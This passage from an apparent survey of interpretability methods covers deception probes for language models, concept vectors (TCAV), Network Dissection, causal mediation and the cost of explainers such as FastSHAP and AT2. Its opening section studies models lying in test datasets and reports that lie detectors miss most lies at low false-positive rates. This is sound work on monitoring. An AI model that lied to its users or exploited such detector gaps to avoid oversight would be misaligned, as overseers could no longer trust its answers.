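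A high score on this dataset can also be misleading. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge scores 0.916 without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies that all consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." They tested several directions based on the difference between honest and deceptive role-play. At Llama's middle layer, none scored above the range for random directions.

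One remedy is to use more varied data. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) found that probes restricted to the main differences between role-played characters transferred better than probes on raw activations. In Al Zami and colleagues' tests, a probe trained on several datasets together did as well as their best role-play direction, as long as they left out the denials of knowledge. Another option is to use a separate probe for each type of deception instead of a universal lie detector. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that choosing the best single one improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit, because those probes were chosen after the results were known.

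A detector that scores lies higher than honest answers on average may still not be good enough for practical use. When Al Zami and colleagues set the thresholds to flag 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors they tested caught at least half the lies on any model.

### The cost and quality of labels

A probe takes very little computation. For a model with 8 billion parameters and activations 4,096 numbers wide, a linear probe adds about 8,000 operations per prediction, while the model uses about 16 billion per token. Most of the effort goes into getting the labels, and the number required varies widely. Voita and Titov used about 950,000 labelled words from an existing collection of parsed text, and Elazar and colleagues used 100,000. One of the probes in Al Zami and colleagues' comparison used 3,285 labelled transcripts, about half of them lies.

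Language models can now write the labels, which saves money but changes what a probe's score measures. In Yoo and Skapars' study, GPT-4o labelled each response as honest, ambiguous or deceptive, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous ones. The score therefore measures how well the probe agrees with GPT-4o on the remaining responses. Random labelling mistakes would lower even a perfect probe's score. But if the labelling model marked every evasive answer as deceptive, a probe that detected only evasiveness could get a perfect score.

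Generated examples can also contain unintended patterns. Al Zami and colleagues had Claude Opus write 60 questions that the target model could answer and 60 that nobody could. They followed every question with the same denials of knowledge and used the difference in average activations between the two groups to detect false denials. This separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. However, a classifier given only the questions told the two groups apart 95% of the time, so the activations may partly reflect the questions' topic or style. For a second set, Claude wrote the questions in matched pairs, but the classifier still told them apart 86% of the time.

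Labels for lies are also harder to reuse than labels for grammar. Grammatical labels don't depend on the model being studied, so researchers can use one parsed collection with any number of models. But the same answer can be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another, so researchers have to check what each new model believes before labelling its answers.

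## Example sets that define a concept

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in activation space. Moving an activation slightly in that direction shows how the target model's output responds, which the probe's accuracy doesn't measure. Users can therefore define a concept with examples, such as photographs of striped things, and measure how the concept affects a prediction. The result depends on which examples they choose and what they compare those examples with.

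### How TCAV works

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find out whether stripes matter when an image network recognises zebras, a user takes six steps:

1. Collect images of striped things and a set of random images.
2. Run the network on both sets and record the activations at one layer.
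3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations.
4. Take the vector $v$ perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side. This is the *concept activation vector* (CAV).
5. For each zebra image, compute how fast the zebra score changes as the activation moves along $v$.
6. Report the share of zebra images for which this rate is positive.

The rate in step 5 is a directional derivative,

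$$S(x) = \nabla h\bigl(a(x)\bigr)\cdot v,$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation for image $x$ and $h$ computes the zebra score from it.

For example, suppose the layer has two neurons. The striped images have activations (2, 2) and (3, 1), and the random images have (0, 0) and (1, −1). The boundary with the widest margin is the line $a_1 + a_2 = 2$, so $v$ points along (1, 1). If the zebra score is $3a_2 - a_1^2$, its gradient is $(-2a_1, 3)$, and the rate is $3 - 2a_1$. (The length of $v$ doesn't affect the sign.)

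| Zebra image's activation | Gradient | Rate along (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | (0, 3) | 3 |
| (1, 2) | (−2, 3) | 1 |
| (1, 3) | (−2, 3) | 1 |
| (2, 1) | (−4, 3) | −1 |

Three of the four rates are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. It would still be 0.75 if the positive rates were a thousand times smaller, because the score depends only on their signs. In many networks, the class score is a linear function of the last hidden layer. The gradient at that layer is the same for every image, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

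Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on four networks trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. Each picture had a caption, and each network was trained with a different share of wrong captions. Testing the networks on pictures without captions showed roughly how much each one relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores closely matched these estimates. Fifty people also looked at heatmaps of important pixels for two of the networks and identified the more important concept 52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

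### Repeated runs and unstable signs

Any set of images, even a random one, produces a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random images, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. This removed a spurious result in which dots seemed important for zebras at one layer. But every run uses the same concept images, so the test can't detect a flaw in them. Very small effects can also be statistically significant. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs passes the test.

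More random images make the vector more stable but may not stabilize the score. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove that the vector's variance falls in proportion to $1/N$ for $N$ random examples. But in most of their experiments, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant. They attribute this to inputs whose rate is close to zero, where a tiny change in the vector can flip the rate's sign. They recommend dividing the random examples into several sets and averaging the scores.

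Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) disagree in *α-TCAV*. They use all the examples for one vector and replace each yes-or-no vote with

$$\Phi\left(\kappa\,\frac{S(x)}{\tau(x)}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\tau(x)$ is the standard deviation of $S(x)$ due to sampling. With $\kappa = 1$, a rate one standard deviation above zero counts as 0.84 instead of 1. Under their assumptions, this is the probability that the true rate is positive. A smaller $\kappa$ gives the same average score as several separate runs, with no more variance.

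This is a better use of the examples, but it doesn't make neutral concepts easy to recognise. Schnoor and colleagues find that if the true rate is zero and $\kappa = 1$, the vote for an input is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however many examples the user has. A smaller $\kappa$ keeps such votes closer to 0.5 but also understates real effects.

### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) names individual neurons instead of finding a direction for each concept. It uses Broden, a collection of images in which people have marked most concepts pixel by pixel. For each neuron, the method highlights the places where its activation is in the top 0.5%, then compares this region $M$ with the region $L$ that shows a concept:

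$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}.$$

Both areas are totals over the dataset. The neuron gets the name of the concept with the highest score, if that score is above 0.04. This is a loose standard, since two regions of equal size pass if they share 8% of their area.

Bau and colleagues asked people whether the names their method gave to neurons in AlexNet, an early image network, described what activated those neurons. Among neurons that people had already found interpretable, raters accepted 71% of the method's names in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first. They accepted 91% and 82%, respectively, of names written by people.

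Bau and colleagues tested whether single neurons were worth naming by applying a random rotation to the last convolutional layer, which mixes the neurons without losing information. The number of distinct concepts that matched a neuron fell by 80%, so the original neurons match concepts much better than random directions do. But a neuron's name doesn't show whether it affects a prediction, and the method only works for labelled concepts.

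### Two probe datasets for one network

The labelled images used to explain a network are often called a *probe dataset*. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared two parts of Broden, ADE20K (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), in the experiment described at the start. That experiment changed the explanation of "hockey arena" from ice rinks to roads. The network recognised 365 kinds of scene. They explained each class by fitting a sparse logistic regression that predicts the network's output from the labelled concepts, and used Network Dissection to name neurons. Network Dissection named one neuron a "pool table" detector with ADE20K and a "horse" detector with Pascal.

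They also computed CAVs for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the combined data. The vectors separated images with and without the concept well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 for ADE20K and 0.88 for Pascal. But the average cosine similarity between a concept's ADE20K and Pascal vectors was below 0.1, and even for "ceiling" it was only 0.27.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections are responsible. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but 0.5% of ADE20K images. They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the target's training data, though few large collections have concept labels.

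### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" suggests that the network recognises the toilet first. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether this was plausible by training linear classifiers to detect each concept from an image network's features. They scored concepts and classes by average precision, adjusted for how common each one was. Concepts had lower median scores than classes: 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for scene classes, and 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species in a collection of bird photographs. The scene network scored 43.3% on bathrooms, and the five main concepts in one explanation of that class all scored lower, from 9.6% (screen door) to 39.9% (toilet).

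This is a good reason to doubt such explanations, but the comparison favours the classes. The scene network had trained directly on its classes, whereas the concept classifiers could only reuse existing features and had far fewer images. A network might also use a concept that it detects unreliably if it has other evidence.

### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues also ran a study with 125 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten images and marked which concepts were present. A program used these answers to calculate scores for four possible classes, and the participant then guessed the network's prediction. A comparison group saw example images for each class instead of concepts.

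| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognised when present | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | Not applicable | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column uses the class that scored highest according to the participant's answers. Concepts helped only slightly more than example images and took longer to use.

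Participants also chose how many concepts they wanted, after seeing that longer explanations matched more of the network's predictions. Given options from 4 to 64, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use at most 32 concepts. This limit is based mainly on preferences, since accuracy barely changed between 8 and 32 concepts and nobody tried the task with 64. Network Dissection uses far more, with 1,197 Broden concepts.

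### Confounded example sets

A CAV describes the difference between two sets of examples, so it depends on the comparison set as much as on the concept set. In the two-neuron example, suppose the second neuron responds to grass, and the user replaces the random images with outdoor photographs that have activations (0, 3) and (1, 4). The CAV now points along (1, −1), partly away from grass. The rate becomes $-2a_1 - 3$, which is negative for all four zebra images, so the TCAV score falls from 0.75 to 0 even though the network and the striped images are unchanged.

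*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem with a network that detects melanoma. With random images for comparison, the classifiers for medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate. Using images that experts had marked as lacking the concept raised accuracy to 60–75%. But concepts with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, then often had the most similar vectors, probably because they shared a comparison set. Many of the TCAV scores agreed between layers and matched medical expectations, so judging them by plausibility alone would have missed the problem. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of scores was meaningful.

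The linear classifier can also give the wrong direction even when the examples are well chosen. Suppose one neuron's activation is stripes plus brightness, and another's is brightness alone. The classifier can detect stripes perfectly by subtracting the second from the first, so its vector is (1, −1). But adding stripes to an image changes only the first neuron, so the right direction is (1, 0). If the class score is $a_1 + 2a_2$, stripes raise it at a rate of 1, but the classifier's vector gives a rate of −1.

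In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) recommend subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it. This gives (1, 0) in the example if both sets are equally bright on average. They tested the method on artificial birds. Each species depended on a single part, such as the wings, so the network had to use that part. For two of the three networks, their method measured this dependence perfectly, but the classifier-based CAVs didn't. Every method succeeded on the third. The distortion may also partly explain the low similarity that Ramaswamy and colleagues found, since they compared classifier-based vectors.

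Taking the difference between averages doesn't correct a confounded set, however. If most of the striped images contain grass and the comparison images don't, the difference will partly represent grass. Pahde and colleagues note that a classifier's weights may be better for detecting whether a concept is present.

### Entangled concepts

Two concepts can have similar vectors because they occur together in the target's training data. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on artificial images of coloured shapes in which only triangles could be red. When they tested the class "striped triangles", *red* got a high TCAV score, although colour wasn't part of the class definition. *Red* didn't get a high score when colours and shapes were independent.

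They consider the score misleading because the network recognised every striped triangle in the test. But the network could still have used red as extra evidence without making mistakes, since every red shape in this data was a triangle. Changing a shape's colour and running the network again could test this.

Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing the CAVs of related concepts to see whether their similarities make sense. Kim and colleagues suggest training a *relative* CAV, which separates one concept from related ones, such as stripes from dots and mesh. This makes the comparison more specific, but the result describes stripes relative to those patterns.

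### Disagreement between layers

A concept can have a positive effect at one layer and a negative effect at another, partly because networks aren't linear. For example, a ReLU turns a step of +1 into +1 if the activation is 2, but into 0 if the activation is −2. Adding a fixed vector at one layer therefore isn't usually equivalent to adding a fixed vector at the next. Nicolson and colleagues prove that the two can be equivalent for every input only if the function between the layers is a linear function plus one whose output stays the same when the first vector is added to its input.

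TCAV can give opposite directions for a concept's effect on a class at different layers of the same network. In a network trained on ordinary photographs, for 14% of the combinations of concept and class, the direction at a quarter or more of the layers was the opposite of that at the rest. For the artificial shapes, the figure was 23%. The classifiers for shapes were over 93% accurate at every layer, but the scores for *cross* still pointed in opposite directions at two layers.

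Testing several layers can reveal a disagreement between them but not resolve it. In the melanoma network, a ruler in the photograph seemed to make a malignant prediction more likely at one layer and less likely at another. The classifiers at the two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer either layer.

### Paired sentences and the natural indirect effect

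Pairs of inputs that differ in a concept can also define it. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses such pairs to find the parts of a language model that carry gender bias. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives *he* a probability of 3.1% and *she* 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio is 13.1. The *total effect* is the proportional change, $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or about 93.

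To measure how much of this passes through one component $z$, such as a neuron, they run the model on the nurse sentence but set $z$ to the value it has for the man sentence. If $y(u)$ is the original ratio for sentence $u$, the *natural indirect effect* is

$$\text{NIE}_z = \mathbb{E}_u\left[\frac{y_{z \leftarrow \text{man}}(u)}{y(u)} - 1\right].$$

If changing one neuron raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, its indirect effect would be 1, about 1% of the total. The *natural direct effect* is measured the opposite way, by changing the word but keeping $z$ at its original value.

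Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 examples for testing neurons. To test attention heads, which move information between tokens, they used existing sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and changed *she* to *he*. In the small version of GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them.

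Unlike TCAV, this method measures the effect of an actual change inside the model and needs no classifier. But the pairs can also be confounded. Replacing "nurse" with "man" removes the profession as well as changing the gender, so some of the measured effect may not come from gender. The pronoun pairs have less of this problem. The method also combines one component's response to "man" with the rest of the model's response to "nurse", a state that may not occur with any real sentence.

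### Concept sets written by language models

Concept vectors also work on text. Wenkmann and Garreau used hand-picked positive, negative and neutral adjectives to test a film-review classifier and a small language model. The vectors' variance again fell roughly as $1/N$. More recent studies often have a language model write the examples.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), a study of introspection in language models, uses 20 sentences that express a concept and 20 that express a contrasting one, some of them generated. It takes the difference between their average activations in Llama 3.1 8B as the concept vector. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) has GPT-4.1-mini write ten sentences for the concept and ten for its contrast. For simple nouns, it instead subtracts the average activation for 50 neutral words from the activation for the noun. The choice of comparison matters because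 a vector for courage as opposed to cowardice may differ from one for courage as opposed to neutral text.

*What are They Thinking?* (2026) creates much larger sets, ranging from 8,296 examples for "investigation" to 15,350 for "envy". One copy of a language model writes examples that contain the concept and another writes examples that don't. The instructions change the context every five examples to add variety, and a language model then relabels every example. Relabelling can remove examples that miss the concept, but it won't help if the generator always expresses envy in the same few ways.

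Pairs that differ only in the concept would avoid many of these problems, but they are hard to write, as *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) points out. The paper tests 27 concepts with word pairs such as *accept* and *accepts*. Changing a verb ending is fairly easy, but removing envy from a story usually changes the plot too.

Generated examples make it easy to reduce sampling noise. Averaging over 100 sentences per side instead of ten cuts the variance by a factor of ten, but it doesn't remove systematic differences in style or topic between the two sides. A user can look for such differences by having a second language model write another set and comparing the vectors. Close agreement would be reassuring, though two models trained on similar text could introduce the same differences.

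## Cost per explanation, reuse and access

LIME fits a new surrogate model for every prediction, whereas a probe, a sparse autoencoder or an index of training gradients can be reused for thousands of explanations. Which kind of method takes less compute overall depends on how many explanations someone needs before the target model changes.

### The break-even point

If a method has set-up cost $S$ and marginal cost $m$, the average cost of $n$ explanations is

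$$\frac{S}{n} + m.$$

Li and colleagues took 72 hours to build one of their LoRIF indexes for OLMo-3-7B, then 470 seconds to answer 1,000 queries. If those were the only queries, the average time per query would be about 260 seconds, almost all of it spent building the index. Over 100,000 queries, the average would be about 3 seconds.

Suppose method A takes more to set up than method B but less to run. Their total costs are equal when $S_A + n\,m_A = S_B + n\,m_B$, so A becomes cheaper after

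$$n^* = \frac{S_A - S_B}{m_B - m_A}$$

explanations. A LoGRA index for the same model took 68 hours to build and 782 seconds per 1,000 queries. LoRIF's extra four hours therefore pay off after about 46,000 queries. If one method is cheaper both to set up and to run, there is no break-even point, and only better explanations can justify the other.

All costs in the formula must be in the same unit, which is awkward for human labour and for storage, because storage costs grow with time rather than with the number of queries. If updating the target model means repeating the set-up, $n$ counts only the explanations between one update and the next.

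### FastSHAP

Some methods train a network to predict explanations, accepting a large set-up cost to make each later explanation cheap. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, do this for Shapley values. Kernel SHAP fits a new regression for every prediction, while FastSHAP trains one network on the same regression problem across many inputs. Each training step takes an input $x$, a class $y$ and a random set of features $S$, and adjusts the network's values $\phi_i(x,y)$ to reduce

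$$\Bigl(v_{x,y}(S) - v_{x,y}(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x,y)\Bigr)^2.$$

Training samples feature sets according to Kernel SHAP's weights and doesn't require precomputed Shapley values. Minimizing the training loss gives the exact Shapley values if there is enough data, the network is flexible enough and its values add up to the right total.

FastSHAP can make its predicted feature values add up to the required total by dividing any gap equally among them. For example, if it predicts 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 for three features whose values should add up to 0.9, it adds 0.1 to each. The individual values can still be wrong after this correction.

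On four tabular datasets, FastSHAP needed one pass through its network to get about as close to the true Shapley values as the best sampling method did with at least 200 model evaluations. Standard Kernel SHAP needed up to 2,000 on some datasets. Jethani and colleagues also timed several methods on two image collections, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Their timings imply that FastSHAP's training pays off after roughly this many explanations:

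| Alternative | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP with the same model for missing features | 720 | 125 |
| Kernel SHAP with missing pixels set to zero | 1,530 | 134 |
| Integrated Gradients | 800,000 | 170,000 |
| Grad-CAM, which combines gradients and activations at a late layer | 2 million | 560,000 |

Someone who explains 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and then retrains the classifier would do better with the second method in the table. Training FastSHAP just to save time over a gradient method makes sense only at a very large scale.

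FastSHAP also adds two kinds of error. Its network only approximates the regression's solution, and by default $v$ comes from a second model trained to imitate the target when some features are missing. That model approximates the conditional version of Shapley values, which can assign nonzero values to features the target never uses, though FastSHAP can use the interventional version instead. A user who doubts a Kernel SHAP explanation can draw more samples. FastSHAP doesn't offer this, but a user can run the slower Kernel SHAP on a few dozen inputs to see how far the two disagree.

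Exact Shapley values were infeasible to compute for the images, so Jethani and colleagues removed or kept the highest-ranked regions and measured the effect on accuracy. FastSHAP did better than Kernel SHAP with the same $v$ when regions were removed, but worse when they were kept. These tests give some evidence of how useful the rankings are, but little about the size of the approximation error.

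### DiffMask

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, introduced DiffMask, which predicts the words that a language model can do without. Small classifiers read the target's activations and choose a mask value $z_i$ for each token. DiffMask then replaces the masked tokens with a learned vector $b$,

$$\hat x_i = z_i\,x_i + (1 - z_i)\,b,$$

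and runs the target again. Training masks as many tokens as possible while keeping the output within a set distance of the original. An on-or-off mask has no useful gradient, so during training the classifiers output random values that can be exactly 0 but can also vary smoothly up to 1.

An exhaustive search over a 25-word sentence would have to test 33.6 million subsets of its words. Once trained, DiffMask needs, for each explanation, one forward pass through the target model and a few small classifiers. De Cao and colleagues focus on faithfulness and give no comparable speed-up figure.

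They compared their masks with exact search on sentences of up to 25 words. The masks were optimal for 33% of sentences and had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 81%. For this test, though, they fitted the masks to each sentence separately, so the result measures the error from smoothing the masks but not the error from predicting them.

DiffMask can disagree with exact search and still give the better explanation. In one test, a small network had to decide whether a sequence contained more 8s than 1s. The search kept a single 8, because that was enough to preserve the answer, although the network must have counted both digits. DiffMask gave equal weight to all the 8s and 1s, which is close to the known correct explanation. It has to predict from the activations which inputs the network doesn't need, so it can't choose them after seeing whether the answer changes,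 as the search does.

The argument is persuasive for that example, but it makes errors harder to recognise on real text. DiffMask may keep a word because the target model uses it, or because the classifiers failed to learn that it was unnecessary. Scores for a BERT sentiment model were at least stable across five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

### Trained explainers from 2025 and 2026

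Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, apply the idea to language models with a method called AT2. AT2 scores each part of a prompt by a weighted sum of the attention that part receives, with one learned weight per attention head. To learn the weights, they deleted random parts of each of 2,000 prompts 32 times and measured how the probability of the response changed.

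Learning AT2's weights takes about 64,000 forward passes. Each new explanation then takes less than half a forward pass, while fitting a separate surrogate to each response takes at least 32. AT2 therefore uses less compute in total after about 2,000 explanations, or about 250 if each surrogate takes 256 passes. It was about as accurate as surrogates fitted with many deletions, and weights learned from general instruction data worked about as well as weights learned for the task. Training takes little compute relative to what it saves, probably because AT2 has so few weights to learn.

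*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains an explainer for image classifiers to directly optimise its scores on two common tests. These measure how fast the classifier's confidence falls when the highest-ranked regions are removed, and how fast it rises when they are added to a blank image. The explainer takes 0.016 seconds per explanation, compared with 1.2 seconds for one of the strongest methods that perturb each image separately. The slower method scored higher on the second test (0.638 against 0.611).

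Users can trade some of the speed for accuracy. Three extra training steps on the image being explained raised the trained explainer's score to 0.649 and took 0.55 seconds. Its results on these two tests are weaker evidence because it was trained on them, but Schinagl and colleagues report that it also outperforms the alternatives on other tests. LeGrad, a gradient method that needs no training, took only 0.006 seconds, so the trained explainer never saves time overall compared with LeGrad, however many images it explains.

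FastSHAP's training method is still in use. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to explain classifiers of time series such as heartbeats, which makes explanations about 1,000 times faster. The fast version was competitive with the slow one on real data but became less faithful on artificial data with a weak signal, so *GRAIL* keeps the slow version as a reference.

The amount of set-up training also depends on how varied the inputs are. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its explainers needed more training as the number of situations an agent could be in grew, but that the number of features made little difference.

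### One prompt on a 27-billion-parameter model

The following figures are arithmetic estimates for a 1,000-token prompt, based on an assumed 2 operations per parameter per token for a forward pass and 6 for a forward pass plus a backward pass. They exclude set-up.

| Explanation | Work | Operations | Relative to a gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features at one layer | One forward pass and the encoder | $5.5 \times 10^{13}$ | 0.3 |
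| Plain gradient for one output | One forward and one backward pass | $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ | 1 |
| Descriptions of 50 activations | 25,000 output tokens | $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients with 50 points | 50 gradients | $8.1 \times 10^{15}$ | 50 |
| Descriptions of every activation at one layer | 500,000 output tokens | $2.7 \times 10^{16}$ | 170 |
| LIME with 5,000 samples | 5,000 forward passes on half the words | $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ | 830 |

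The SAE row is based on activations of 5,000 numbers and a dictionary of 131,000 features. An SAE of this size adds about 2% to the computation of the forward pass. LIME takes about five times as much computation as describing every activation.

The factor of 170 applies to a single output. Computing a separate gradient for each token of a 200-token answer would take nearly as much computation as all the descriptions. Generating text tends to use a GPU less efficiently than reading it, so the difference in time may be larger than the difference in operations.

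The comparison changes when set-up is included. Reinforcement learning for the Gemma 3 27B natural language autoencoder (NLA) took 576 GPU-hours. If a GPU sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, it can describe the whole prompt in a little over a minute. For an auditor with 100 prompts, set-up would add nearly 6 GPU-hours per prompt. Set-up would take more GPU time than the descriptions until the auditor had described about 31,000 prompts.

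Influence functions do even more of their computation up front. Computing gradients for 5 million training examples of 500 tokens each takes about $4 \times 10^{20}$ operations, as much as describing every activation in 15,000 prompts. Once the compressed gradients are on disk, a query takes little more computation than computing a plain gradient.

All of these figures grow in proportion to the number of parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, Integrated Gradients with 50 points would take $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations. Sarpong and Commey consider such path methods impractical at that size because they require too much computation.

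### Costs and requirements by method

The figures below come from different models and hardware, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Method family | Set-up cost | Marginal cost | Storage | Human labour | Access needed | After the target is updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | None | One forward and one backward pass | None | None | Weights | Nothing |
| LIME and Kernel SHAP | None | Thousands of model runs, or more | A background sample for SHAP | Choosing the background | Outputs | Check that the background still fits |
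| Trained explainers | 64,000 forward passes for AT2 | One pass through the explainer, or less | The explainer | None | Outputs and typical inputs for FastSHAP; weights for DiffMask and AT2 | Retrain the explainer |
| Counterfactual generators | About eight hours for Polyjuice | Up to 420 forward passes for MiCE | A text generator | Edited sentence pairs for Polyjuice | Outputs; weights and training inputs for MiCE | Nothing for Polyjuice; retrain MiCE |
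| Sparse autoencoders | About 12 GPU-hours for one on a small model | A forward pass and an encoder step | Up to 100 tebibytes of activations per location | Checking feature descriptions | Weights and suitable text | Test for transfer, then continue training or retrain |
| Activation verbalisers | 10 to 576 GPU-hours | About 500 output tokens per activation for an NLA | One or two models about the size of the target | Checking claims | Weights and suitable text | Test for transfer, then retrain if necessary |
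| Influence functions with stored gradients | One or more passes over the training data | A gradient and dot products | About 580 GB for 5 million examples | None | Weights and training data; checkpoints for TracIn | Recompute the index |
| Integrated Hessians | None | 2,560 Hessian products for ten words | None | Choosing a baseline | Weights | Nothing |
| Probes and concept vectors | Little computation | About 8,000 operations for a probe | A few thousand numbers | From dozens of examples to about a million labels | Weights | Retrain, and relabel if the labels depend on the model |

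### Access for auditors, researchers and developers

An outside auditor often has access only to the target's outputs, which is enough for LIME, SHAP, paraphrase tests, Polyjuice and purpose-built test sentences if the developer allows enough queries. Many of these methods also need probabilities. If the service returns only text, the auditor has to estimate them by repeating each query, which multiplies the number of queries per explanation. FastSHAP can also work from outputs, but it needs a large collection of typical inputs, which outsiders may not have for a proprietary model.

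A researcher with an open model can also use gradients, probes, SAEs, verbalisers and AT2. Influence functions need the training data as well, and most open models are released without it. This is one reason Li and colleagues used OLMo and Apertus, whose developers have published their training data, though the published data may cover only part of training.

Only the developer can collect information while the model trains. Training computes gradients and then discards them, so most influence methods have to compute them again. *Traceprop* (2026) compresses and stores each example's gradient during training, along with the file it came from. A developer has to decide before training to do this or to save the checkpoints that TracIn needs.

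The developer could run these methods for an auditor without handing over the weights or data, but the auditor would have to trust that the developer used the right model and the complete dataset. Verbalisers may reduce the need for training data, as they did in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit, but they still need the target's activations.

Even full access doesn't provide the labels that a probe needs.

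### Public releases of trained tools

$S$ is close to zero for anyone who downloads a Gemma Scope SAE or one of the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for open models, so using one for a single prompt can be worthwhile.

Releasing only code saves users less computation. The library *dattri-LLM* (2026) makes training-data attribution 3.2 times faster on average than the fastest existing libraries, but each user still has to compute the gradients.

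A downloaded tool also comes with its developers' choices of layer, training text and random seed. If an SAE lacks a feature for a rare behaviour, everyone who uses it to audit the model will miss that behaviour, so their agreement is weak evidence that the behaviour is absent. Users who can't afford to train an SAE can't check whether another seed gives the same explanation. Developers could help by releasing several versions trained with different seeds, even if only for one layer.

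*ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) takes reuse furthest by training a single explainer on artificial datasets. The explainer then estimates Shapley-style values for new tabular data without running the target model. It performed about as well as explainers trained on two to ten real SHAP explanations.

This helps when no other method is possible, but it relies heavily on the new case resembling the artificial ones. Because the explainer never runs the target model, it can't distinguish two models that make the same predictions on the data but use different features.
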